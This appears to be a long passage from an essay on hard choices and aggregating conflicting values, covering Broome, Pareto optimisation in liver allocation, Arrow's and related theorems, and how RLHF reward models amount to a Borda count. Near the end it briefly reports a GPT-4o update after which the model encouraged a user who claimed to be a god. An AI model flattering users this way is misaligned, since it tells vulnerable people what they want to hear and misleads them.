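John Broome attributes hard choices to vagueness in the word "better". In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares a shade of orange with a range of colours running from red to purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely are not, and those in between are borderline. One can make "redder" precise in several ways, and a colour is definitely redder only if it is redder on all of them. Broome argues that "better" works the same way. An arbiter could calculate which option is better on each precise version of "better" and report the results that hold on all of them. In borderline cases there would be nothing more to find out, just as an exact count of hairs does not settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

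Broome used to rest much of his case on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to take his holidays in large countries and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is a borderline case. Applied to France and Ireland, the principle implies that France is definitely large. Applied to France and China, it implies that France is definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, and he has other arguments. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the small-improvement argument does not refute him, because the improved option may also be a borderline case, so the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

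The account that suits Leibniz best, which only a minority hold, is that choices are hard only because we don't know how the options compare. One of the student's options is better, or they are exactly equal, but he can't tell which. That would also explain why a small improvement to one option doesn't change his mind. Wang replies that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, and still find the choice hard. A defender can answer that he still wouldn't know how those two things compare. The defender may be right, but nobody has proposed a way to observe how they compare. If an AI system gave the student an answer, he couldn't check it the way he could check arithmetic by casting out nines.

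### Choosing the weights

Engineers build systems without waiting for philosophers to settle this question. Their most common method is scalarisation, which gives each objective a weight and combines them all into one number. Wang describes how a self-driving car uses this method to choose its path many times during a journey. The software adds up weighted penalties for danger, discomfort, slow progress, drifting from the centre of the lane and energy use, then picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible moral judgement about how to distribute risk among people on the road.

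The same method would give the student an answer. Let w be the weight on the war effort and 1 − w the weight on his mother's welfare. With the scores used earlier, joining gets 8w + 2(1 − w) and staying gets 2w + 8(1 − w), so joining scores higher whenever w is above one half. But the student was stuck because he could not say how much the war mattered compared with his mother. Scalarisation takes that comparison as given, though it is meant to supply it. This is harmless for Grace, who has a weight and can defend it, but the student's answer would depend on a weight that somebody else had made up.

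People's choices may not reveal the weights they give to different values. Wang considers someone who goes to Lisbon, which is cheaper, rather than to Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. She may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the choice hard and picked arbitrarily, or found it hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. The booking is the same in all three cases, so a system trained on bookings would record a preference that may never have existed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that a ranking leaves out people's reasons for it. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste and omit the arguments that might have persuaded either group.

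The difficulty remains when values are written down in words, as in constitutional AI, where developers train a language model to follow a list of principles. Spizzirri remarks that "be helpful and harmless" states the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without resolving it. Wang adds that the trade-offs still happen during training, when developers build the principles into a function that scores each of the model's answers with a single number.

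### Where should a liver go?

Pareto optimisation doesn't use weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The computer discards every dominated option and returns the rest, called the Pareto frontier. Within the frontier, choosing an option that is better on one objective always means doing worse on another. The method never compares an amount of one value with an amount of another, so it is safe to use even on incommensurable options.

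Wang's main example is a study by Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Sending a liver to the sickest patient in the country reduces regional inequality, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. The study, *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared hundreds of possible rules from seven families of schemes. The researchers ran each rule 20 times in a simulation based on patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011.

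In one family, most patients are ranked by a score:

medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 500 miles away, while another has an urgency of 28 and is 100 miles away. Each patient's score is their urgency minus λ times their distance in miles. If λ is 0.01, the scores are 30 and 27, and the liver goes to the distant patient. If λ is 0.02, the scores are 25 and 26, and it goes to the nearer one. The scores tie when λ is 0.0175. λ is an exchange rate between urgency and miles, and once someone has set it, the computer can rank those patients for any liver without further moral guidance.

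To compare the rules, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They could then identify rules that did worse than another rule on at least one measure and no better on any. This helps in a value dispute, because nobody who cares only about those outcomes has a reason to defend such a rule. The simulations also showed how much of one good a policymaker would have to give up to get more of another. They did not show which of the remaining rules to adopt, and the researchers left that choice to the transplant community.

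The community might have reasons not to choose the rule with the fewest deaths. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, report that this was a scoring rule using a machine-learning estimate of each patient's risk of dying, and they doubt whether doctors and patients would accept a "black box". The rule could also leave larger regional differences than another rule on the frontier, and some people would accept a few more deaths to reduce them.

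The frontier also depends on judgement, because the researchers had to decide what to measure. A rule that is dominated on four measures may not be dominated once someone adds a fifth. Kasiske and colleagues suggest that transplant rates may be a better measure of regional inequality than the usual one, which compares how sick patients are when they get a liver. The simulations can also be wrong. Before a 2013 change in the rules, the standard simulator predicted that the death rate among patients in the most urgent category would rise from 458 to 502 per 100 years on the waiting list, but the recorded rate fell from 542 to 396.

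In February 2020 the United States adopted a system for allocating donor livers based on circles around the donor hospital. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports criticism that the circles do not account for population, since a circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia covers the whole mid-Atlantic region, while one around Salt Lake City covers mostly sparsely populated land.

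Later work offers ways to choose among rules automatically. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) describes an algorithm that looks for the greatest total welfare, provided every region gains enough to take part. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, maximises the expected benefit of transplants but forbids passing over a patient at high risk of imminent death for a marginal gain. Both methods narrow the choice by adding a value judgement, which may be a good one but does not come from the frontier. The first method adds a judgement about what regions may demand, and the second adds one about what risk counts as too high.

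### What an optimiser cannot tell apart

Wang argues that AI agents have two separate problems with hard choices, the first of which he calls the identification problem. A scalarising agent never finds options incommensurable, because one total is always higher or the two are equal. Pareto optimisation does leave options unranked, but it also does so when the choice isn't hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating the cake are both on the frontier, since each is better in some respect. So are two baskets of fruit when a shopper is exactly indifferent between them. An agent that looked only at the frontier could not distinguish these cases from the student's.

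This problem can arise even without disagreement. Wang imagines that all ethicists agree, with complete certainty, about which values matter, and also agree that no precise set of weights is correct. They would then agree that certain choices are hard, and an agent with precise weights would disagree with all of them. He also thinks that people would distrust such an agent, just as we would worry about the student if he had found his choice easy. Such distrust seems plausible for an AI system that advises on whether to leave one's mother, but much less so for one that ranks livers by a published formula.

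Even an agent that recognised a hard choice would face what Wang calls the resolution problem. He defines resolving a hard choice as going from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. When the student decides to fight, he changes what he cares about and becomes a somewhat different person. Wang holds that AI agents cannot do this, because even those that modify their own reward functions do so within a learning procedure that people designed for their own purposes. He accepts this on the authority of experts and does not try to prove it. One could object that the student can resolve his choice even though he did not design his own upbringing.

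Solving the resolution problem may not help an arbiter, though. If the machine revised its own objectives and came to prefer that the student fight, the student would still have no preference. Similarly, two people in a dispute would have to change their own priorities, and a change in the machine's priorities gives them no obvious reason to do so.

### Should the machine stop and ask?

According to Wang, Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should halt and wait for human input. This follows naturally from Chang's account of parity. If people settle hard choices by committing themselves to an option, a machine that picks for them deprives them of the chance to commit.

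Wang has several objections. Chang does not specify whether she means language models that give advice or systems that act on their own, which raise different problems. She assumes that machines acting for us should recognise hard choices, although people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot. She also defines a hard choice by the reasons a person has, but Wang thinks no AI system responds to reasons. The most persuasive objection is practical. A car that handed control back to the driver at every hard choice would be useless and dangerous. Wang also thinks tossing a coin is fine for trivial hard choices, such as choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though Chang would deny this.

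The practical objection to halting is weaker in the disputes an arbiter would handle, because a council or a hospital usually has time to think. The liver case also suggests a way to avoid most of the interruptions. The computer can halt for a human decision about the rule instead of about each liver. People can spend months arguing about λ and settle it once, and the computer can then rank patients at any hour without further input.

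Telling an AI system to halt and await human input leaves open which human should answer, and in a value disagreement that is much of the problem. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's idea to the design of AI systems and point out that she developed it for a single person or authority. When a hard choice affects many people with different interests and unequal power, resolving it becomes a matter of politics. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to create channels through which those people can dissent.

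### Prices, words and juries

A sceptic might say that this difficulty is overstated, because societies put different values on one scale every day. Governments build some safety barriers and not others, and health services pay for some treatments and refuse others. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes two ways to make such decisions explicit. One is to balance the values against each other. The other is to rank them, as the medical ethicist Robert Veatch does when he puts equal treatment above total benefit.

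There is a good argument for using one rate consistently, even if no rate is correct. Suppose a government accepts 500,000 hours of delay to save a life on one road but refuses to accept 20,000 hours to save a life on another. If it reversed both decisions, it would save the same number of lives with 480,000 fewer hours of delay. Any single rate would prevent this waste, whether it was Grace's or Henry's. So an arbiter could help by finding such inconsistencies, and both of them should welcome that. But the argument gives no reason to prefer either rate. A society's choice of a rate shows that it needed to decide, but many other rates may have been equally defensible.

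Another reply is that language models can already identify hard choices. A good one, given a description of the student's situation, can probably explain why the choice is hard. Wang accepts this but argues that the model is predicting what people would say, not weighing objectives of its own. He also doubts that training data can teach a model to label incommensurable options reliably, because people seldom distinguish them from equal options or from cases where they are unsure. The model's probabilities don't provide the label either, since a probability of one half for each answer could indicate uncertainty or equal options.

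Some of this asks more of the machine than people can provide. If a person and a language model both decline to rank A and B, and both decline again after a small improvement to A, their behaviour does not reveal whether they think the options incommensurable or are merely unsure. And somebody who wants advice may not need the adviser to have objectives of its own. A correct warning that a choice is hard would be useful whatever produced it. (Whether models give consistent answers to moral questions is a separate matter.)

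Wang suggests using many sets of weights at once. He takes the idea from a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. In Wang's version, an agent would contain several reward functions with slightly different weights, and it would prefer one option to another only if every function ranked that option higher.

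Suppose the permissible weights on the war effort run from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, joining scores 4.4 and staying scores 5.6. At 0.6 the scores are reversed, so the jury is split. The better post raises joining's score for the war from 8 to 9. Every juror prefers this to the original post, but at 0.4 joining still loses, by 4.8 to 5.6. The jury therefore remains split, as in the small-improvement argument. If the post were important enough for joining to score 12 for the war, every juror would favour joining and the choice would no longer be hard.

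The method can also rank some gambles whose outcomes are incommensurable. In a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare, one gamble gives a slightly improved version of outcome A on heads and a slightly improved version of outcome B on tails. The other gives the unimproved B on heads and the unimproved A on tails. Neither gamble has the better outcome on heads or on tails, since A and B are incommensurable even after the improvement. But every juror who averages over the two sides of the coin prefers the first gamble, because it has the improved version of both outcomes. Hare also thinks one should take the first gamble.

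Wang has not built or tested such an agent, and he leaves open who would set the range of weights. If the range were 0.55 to 0.6, the jury would tell the student to go to war. Rival accounts of hard choices could also use much the same calculation. Broome could treat the jurors as precise versions of "better", and someone who thinks choices are hard only because we don't know the answer could treat them as guesses at the correct weights. When the jury splits, Broome would expect nothing more to find out, but the other person would recommend looking further.

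For a dispute between people, the obvious range is one that covers the weights they hold. If the range ran from Grace's weight to Henry's, the jury would be unanimous about the speed limit only when Grace and Henry already agreed.

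## Can people's rankings be combined without an arbitrary choice of rule?

Grace and Henry disagree about one number. A town or a hospital usually has many people who disagree about several options, and no range of weights will make them unanimous. An arbiter could instead collect a ranking of the options from each person and combine the rankings with an aggregation rule. A computer can apply the rule instantly, but somebody has to choose it, and sensible rules can produce different winners from the same rankings.

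### One vote, three winners

Suppose 83 residents rank three routes for a bypass, X, Y and Z:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Z | X | Y |
| 10 | Z | Y | X |
| 25 | X | Y | Z |
| 18 | Y | X | Z |
| 10 | Y | Z | X |

The simplest rule, plurality, counts only first choices. Route Z wins with 30, ahead of Y with 28 and X with 25, even though 43 of the 83 residents think Z is the worst route.

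The town could instead take a majority vote on each pair of routes. X would beat Y by 45 to 38 and Z by 43 to 40, so X is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other option head to head.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it and adds up the points across voters. Here a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Y wins with 91 points, against 88 for X and 70 for Z.

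Changing the points for each place won't make the rules agree. If a first place earns 1 point and a second place earns s, then X gets 25 + 38s, Y gets 28 + 35s and Z gets 30 + 10s. Z wins if s is below 0.08, and Y wins for any higher value below 1. X never wins, although a majority prefers it to each of its rivals.

There is a good case for both X and Y. The case for X is that 45 residents prefer it to Y, while 38 prefer Y. The case for Y is that X does not seem to do better when whole ballots are compared, since each comes last on 20 ballots and Y has three more first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this kind of argument back to Borda and Condorcet, and finds good arguments on both sides.

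A town that chose Condorcet's method would also need a plan for votes with no Condorcet winner. Suppose three doctors have to rank three principles for allocating kidneys. Irene puts youth first, then urgency, then waiting time. James puts urgency first, then waiting time, then youth. Kate puts waiting time first, then youth, then urgency. A majority prefers youth to urgency (Irene and Kate), urgency to waiting time (Irene and James), and waiting time to youth (James and Kate). The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each doctor's own ranking is consistent. If the doctors vote on two principles and then match the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

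Researchers disagree about how often cycles occur. If every ranking is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow. But in practice some rankings are more likely than others, and *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several researchers who argue that cycles are rare.

### Arrow's theorem

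Condorcet and Borda each defended a particular rule. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them all. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
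- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options from better to worse. It may contain ties but not cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the result ranks A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

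Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people.

Pairwise majority voting gives no ordering in the kidney case. The Borda count always gives one, but it violates independence. Suppose 4 of the 25 residents who ranked the routes X, Y, Z change their ballots to X, Z, Y. Nobody has changed how they rank X against Y, yet Y drops to 87 points and X wins with 88.

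The kidney case also shows why the conditions conflict. A group is decisive if the result ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever other people think. Suppose Irene and James are decisive together. Since both put urgency above waiting time, the result must too. If the result ranks youth level with urgency or higher, it also ranks youth above waiting time, which only Irene wants. If it ranks youth below urgency, only James wants that. Either way, one doctor prevails over the other two on some pair of principles, and by independence that doctor will prevail whenever the three divide over that pair in the same way.

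This power then extends to other pairs. Suppose Irene has it, so that the result puts youth above waiting time even when she alone ranks them that way. Now suppose she ranks youth first, waiting time second and urgency third, while James and Kate put waiting time above both of the others. The result puts youth above waiting time because Irene has that power, and waiting time above urgency because all three doctors agree on that. It must therefore put youth above urgency, however James and Kate rank those two. By independence, Irene always gets her way on that pair. Similar steps show that she gets her way on every other pair too, which makes her a dictator.

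We can split any decisive group of two or more people this way. The Pareto condition makes the whole staff decisive, so we can start with everyone and keep finding smaller decisive groups until one contains only a single person.

### Gaining by a false ballot

The four residents who moved Y to the bottom of their ballots might have been lying, pretending to think Y was worse than Z so that X would win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem affects a wide class of voting rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, their theorem covers rules that accept every combination of rankings, always choose exactly one winner and have at least three options that can win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there is some situation where a voter does better by submitting a false ranking.

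Every rule the town has considered offers opportunities of this kind. Under plurality, if three of X's supporters vote for Y, then Y beats Z by 31 to 30, and they get their second choice instead of their last. Under majority voting, with the Borda count as a fallback when there is a cycle, two residents are enough. If 2 of the 18 who rank the routes Y, X, Z move X to the bottom, Z beats X by 42 to 41. This creates a cycle, and Y then wins on points. (These examples need a few people to act together, but in a closer vote one would do.)

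Not all strategic voting is objectionable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees see nothing wrong with voting for a compromise one prefers to the likely winner, as the three plurality voters do. Ranking a rival below an option one thinks is worse seems less innocent. Borda reportedly answered the complaint by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people.

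Others rely on the difficulty of working out which lie would work. A voter needs to know roughly how everyone else will vote, and under some rules the calculation can be infeasible in large elections. An AI system that predicted other people's ballots and searched for lies that would work would weaken this protection, so more computing power may make the problem worse.

### When unanimity conflicts with rights

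Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that the Pareto condition, which seems the safest of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with a very modest idea of personal freedom. He argued that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would like your walls to be white.

His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If what each man reads is his own business, then Lewd reading it should rank above nobody reading it, because Lewd prefers that, and nobody reading it should rank above Prude reading it, because Prude prefers that. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the three judgements form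 a cycle.

Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of rankings, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide how society ranks one pair of options that concerns only that person. One response is to admit only preferences that do not meddle in other people's lives. This would exclude much of what people disagree about, since moral convictions about abortion or assisted dying are usually about what everybody may do. Another response is that Sen misdescribes rights. On this view, a person's right to read a book lets him pick it up or leave it alone, but gives him no say over how society ranks the outcomes. This seems a fair description of rights, and it means that an arbiter that respects them has to leave some choices out of its ranking.

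### Premises and conclusions

Leibniz wanted people to agree on premises and calculate the rest. A group that can't agree on its premises might try voting on them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, examine what happens then, using a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
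|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, but wins if it votes only on the conclusion. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

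In another, more extreme example of theirs, three employees should give up a pay rise for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. A computer that took a vote on each claim and reasoned correctly from the results would make them give up the pay rise, which none of them supports.

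List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider a group that has to judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, and the compound claim "P and Q". The group's rule must accept any combination of rational individual judgements, treat all people alike and treat all claims alike. Treating claims alike means that the verdict on each claim depends in the same way on who accepts it. They showed that no such rule always produces collective judgements that are complete and consistent and that include everything that follows from them.

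To prove this for three judges, let P be the claim that there was a contract and Q the claim that there was a breach. In the table, two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Since the three claims have equal support, the rule must accept all of them or reject all of them. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the rule rejects them, then to be complete it must accept that P is false, that Q is false, and that P and Q are both true, which is also contradictory. For an even number of judges, the proof can use a case where half accept P and half deny it.

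The kidney cycle has the same structure if we treat each comparison, such as "youth should come before urgency", as a claim to vote on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work derives Arrow's theorem, at least for rankings without ties, from a more general theorem about judgements.

Groups get round the problem by voting on some claims, treated as premises, and deducing the rest. But List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone certain that the safety device is not worth the money will take this as a reason to doubt that the danger is serious. A group can also require more than a majority. If there are k claims, and the group accepts a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, its judgements are always consistent. With three claims, however, this takes more than two-thirds of the members, and many questions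 will go unanswered. Or the group can choose the consistent set of judgements that differs least from its members' views. In the court's case, this produces a three-way tie between the judges' own opinions.

### Options on a line

Cycles disappear if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose five residents with such preferences want speed limits of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 miles an hour. The limit of 40 beats any higher limit, because the three residents who want 40 or less prefer it, and it beats any lower one for the same reason. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite always beats every other option. Nobody gains by lying either. The resident who wants 50 can change the result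 only by claiming to want less than 40, which would move the limit further from 50.

Some researchers hope that discussion can give preferences this shape. People need to agree only on what the choice is about, not on the answer. In an example from List and colleagues, people discussing energy learn that coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. If they all see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, someone who favours wind will put gas second and coal third.

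List and colleagues tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls, the weekend discussions described earlier. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit a single line. With three options, a ranking fits unless it puts the option in the middle of the line last. In the bypass vote, putting either X or Y in the middle fits the most residents, 63 of 83, or 76 per cent. For the three doctors the share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options. In a million randomly generated votes, Condorcet winners were more common where the share was higher.

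The researchers found that participants' rankings generally fitted a single line better after deliberation than before. The improvement was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who knew more at the end. The researchers had expected the first of these differences because people have already discussed the prominent issues. Agreement about the policies themselves did not generally increase, so it does not explain the improvement.

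This evidence is encouraging and comes from real people, but it is weaker on why the change happens. Nobody assigned participants to learn more or less, so those who ended up knowing most may have differed in other ways. List and colleagues also acknowledge that people can adopt a single-peaked ranking by copying politicians they identify with, without thinking about the dimension. According to PoliSciData's summary of a computational study by Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), deliberation between strongly opinionated participants could make the group's preferences incoherent.

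Discussion also has a drawback even when it works. A person who worries about relying on imported gas might rank both coal and wind above it, which doesn't fit the line between cheap and clean. If discussion changes her ranking to fit, it may have persuaded her, or it may just have taught her that nobody is interested in her concern. For the three doctors, there is no obvious line, because youth, urgency and waiting time are three different considerations and none of them is a compromise between the other two.

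### How much people care

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If 45 residents slightly prefer X to Y and the other 38 will lose their homes under X, most people would want the arbiter to take that into account. Arrow excluded such information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility (a number for how much they value an option) to another's.

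The best-known argument for adding comes from Harsanyi, in a 1955 article on welfare and ethics. He measured utility by asking about gambles. If a woman would be equally happy with Y for certain or with a gamble that gives her X with a probability of 0.7 and Z otherwise, and we set her utility for X at 1 and for Z at 0, then her utility for Y is 0.7. This works if her preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of decision theory. Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences should obey the same axioms, and that society should be indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank everything by a weighted sum,

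W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is the weight on it, and so on. The reason is that a fifty-fifty gamble has a utility halfway between those of its outcomes, for each person and for society. Society's number therefore has to move in fixed proportion to theirs.

But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose Irene wants X, James wants Y, and each of their scales runs from 0 to 1. Then X scores a₁, Irene's weight, and Y scores a₂, James's weight, so the sum favours whoever has the larger weight. Asking more questions about gambles wouldn't determine the weights, because Irene would give the same answers whether she cared desperately or hardly at all. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when each person's utility can be measured but not compared with anyone else's.

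One could score each person's options from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best, and weight everyone equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that this treats a person content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. Comparing people's health or income instead is easier, but someone has to decide that these are what matters.

Even if we could compare people's welfare perfectly, we would still have to choose a rule for combining it. Suppose one policy gives two people welfare of 9 and 3, and another gives them 5 each. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for whoever is worse off. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that, if welfare is fully comparable, a few further conditions eliminate almost every rule except adding up welfare and giving priority to the worst off. People have argued about those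 two for decades.

In a dispute about values, welfare may not be the right thing to measure. Emma thinks that she and Fred must give away their holiday money. How unhappy she would be if they spent it on the holiday has little to do with whether she is right. An arbiter that added up strength of conviction instead would give the most influence to fanatics.

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose that people grade each option in words such as "good" or "poor", and that the option with the highest median grade win. This method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover grading. But the method works only if "good" means roughly the same to everybody. If some people grade much more harshly than others, and the arbiter cannot tell who they are, a similar impossibility result applies.

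### Drawing lots

Harsanyi's axioms imply that if giving the hospital's one kidney to either patient would be equally good, then tossing a coin to decide is just as good as giving it to the first patient. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both patients a chance.

The town could also replace its voting rule with a lottery, drawing one ballot at random and building that resident's favourite route. Everyone would have equal influence and no reason to lie. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more options, drawing a ballot is essentially the only kind of lottery that never rewards a false ranking and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

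In the bypass vote, this gives Z a 36 per cent chance, Y 34 per cent and X 30 per cent, so the route that beats both others head to head is the least likely to win. A single resident with a monstrous idea would have a 1 in 83 chance of seeing it carried out. Other lotteries avoid these results. The American mathematician Peter Fishburn studied one based on the size of majorities, which always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, and gives each of the doctors' principles a one-third chance. But it doesn't guarantee that voters can't gain by lying. The town would therefore still have to choose a lottery, as it had to choose a voting rule.

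### Giving up a condition

Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and a group may decide that it can do without one of them.

A rule for combining rankings could rank one option above another only when everyone agrees. This gives the Pareto frontier, with people in place of objectives, and leaves all the contested comparisons open. A milder change is to allow A to tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks above C. Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, this leads to an oligarchy, a group that decides the ranking of any two options when its members agree, and in which each member can stop an option from ranking above one they prefer.

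Giving up the Pareto condition makes sense when people agree for incompatible reasons. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Similarly, Grace and Henry agreed on a lower speed limit only because their estimates of the lives saved were so different. Overruling everyone is much harder to justify if nobody is mistaken about the facts.

Most voting systems give up independence, and this is probably the least bad choice. Arrow argued that when a candidate dies, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead one. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replies that the condition excludes far more than that. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to help rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, even though Nader was still running. Without independence, however, adding or removing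 an option can change the order of the rest, which gives people a reason to propose options tactically.

Hobbes told people in dispute to accept an arbitrator's reason as right reason, which in effect gives up non-dictatorship. List and Pettit mention a milder arrangement, in which a named person decides only when the group's judgements conflict, and members can appeal.

When a group votes on just two options, a few plausible conditions determine a single rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts all combinations of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and breaks a tie in favour of an option when any voter switches towards it. But somebody has to pick the two options, and the result can depend on that choice. In the bypass vote, Y beats Z but loses to X.

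### A search through every rule

These theorems hold however much computing power is available. Arrow's conditions apply to the collective ranking a rule produces from each combination of individual rankings, however complicated the calculation. Any rule can therefore be written as a table with a row for each combination. With three people and three options, each person has 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so the table has 2,197 rows. It can be filled in with collective rankings in 13 to the power of 2,197 ways, a number with 2,448 digits. Every completed table covers all the combinations, as Arrow requires, but breaks at least one of his other conditions. A language model that always gave the same collective ranking for the same three individual rankings would be equivalent to one of these tables. Developers also choose a rule, sometimes without noticing, when they train a model on conflicting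 judgements or build a mediator such as the Habermas Machine.

The town can still build its bypass, since any of the rules would have given it a route. A computer could help the residents choose a rule by showing them which rules pick the same route, how easily a few false ballots would change the result, and who loses under each rule.

Once the ballots are in, though, it could not settle the choice by putting the rules to a vote. Plurality produces route Z, head-to-head majorities produce X, and the Borda count produces Y, so residents who cared only about the route would rank the rules the way they rank those routes. A vote on the rules would then choose whichever rule was used to count it. The residents would do better to settle on a rule before anyone knows the rankings, when they have to argue about what makes a rule fair without knowing which route it will give them.

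## How do language models combine the conflicting judgments they are trained on?

Developers who train a language model on people's judgements use a rule to combine them, much as residents who hold a vote use a rule to count it, but the developers' rule is part of the training method, where few users would think to look for it. Before anyone asks the model whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, its developers have already combined the views of many annotators, the people who compare answers for them, into a single set of scores.

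### From comparisons to one score

All the leading laboratories use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how developers fit the reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Here r(A) is the score, or reward, of answer A. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

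The formula gives each answer one score for all readers. If 60 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B, it scores A about 0.4 higher than B, just as it would if one person picked A 60 per cent of the time. It therefore treats a moral disagreement between two groups as noise in one person's judgement. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imaginary person a "mythical" user.

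When developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. If the optimisation works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(s × r),

where s measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. Pushing hard for what people like has known side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the method to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

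### The Borda count inside the reward model

In an idealised case, this procedure ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose the developers know what share of annotators prefers each answer in every pair, and the reward model can give any answer any score. Then one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which here means the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen rival. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea behind this result to a 1929 article on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

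When the scores fit the data best, the number of wins the formula predicts for each answer equals its actual number, because otherwise a small change to the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with more actual wins must have the higher scores.

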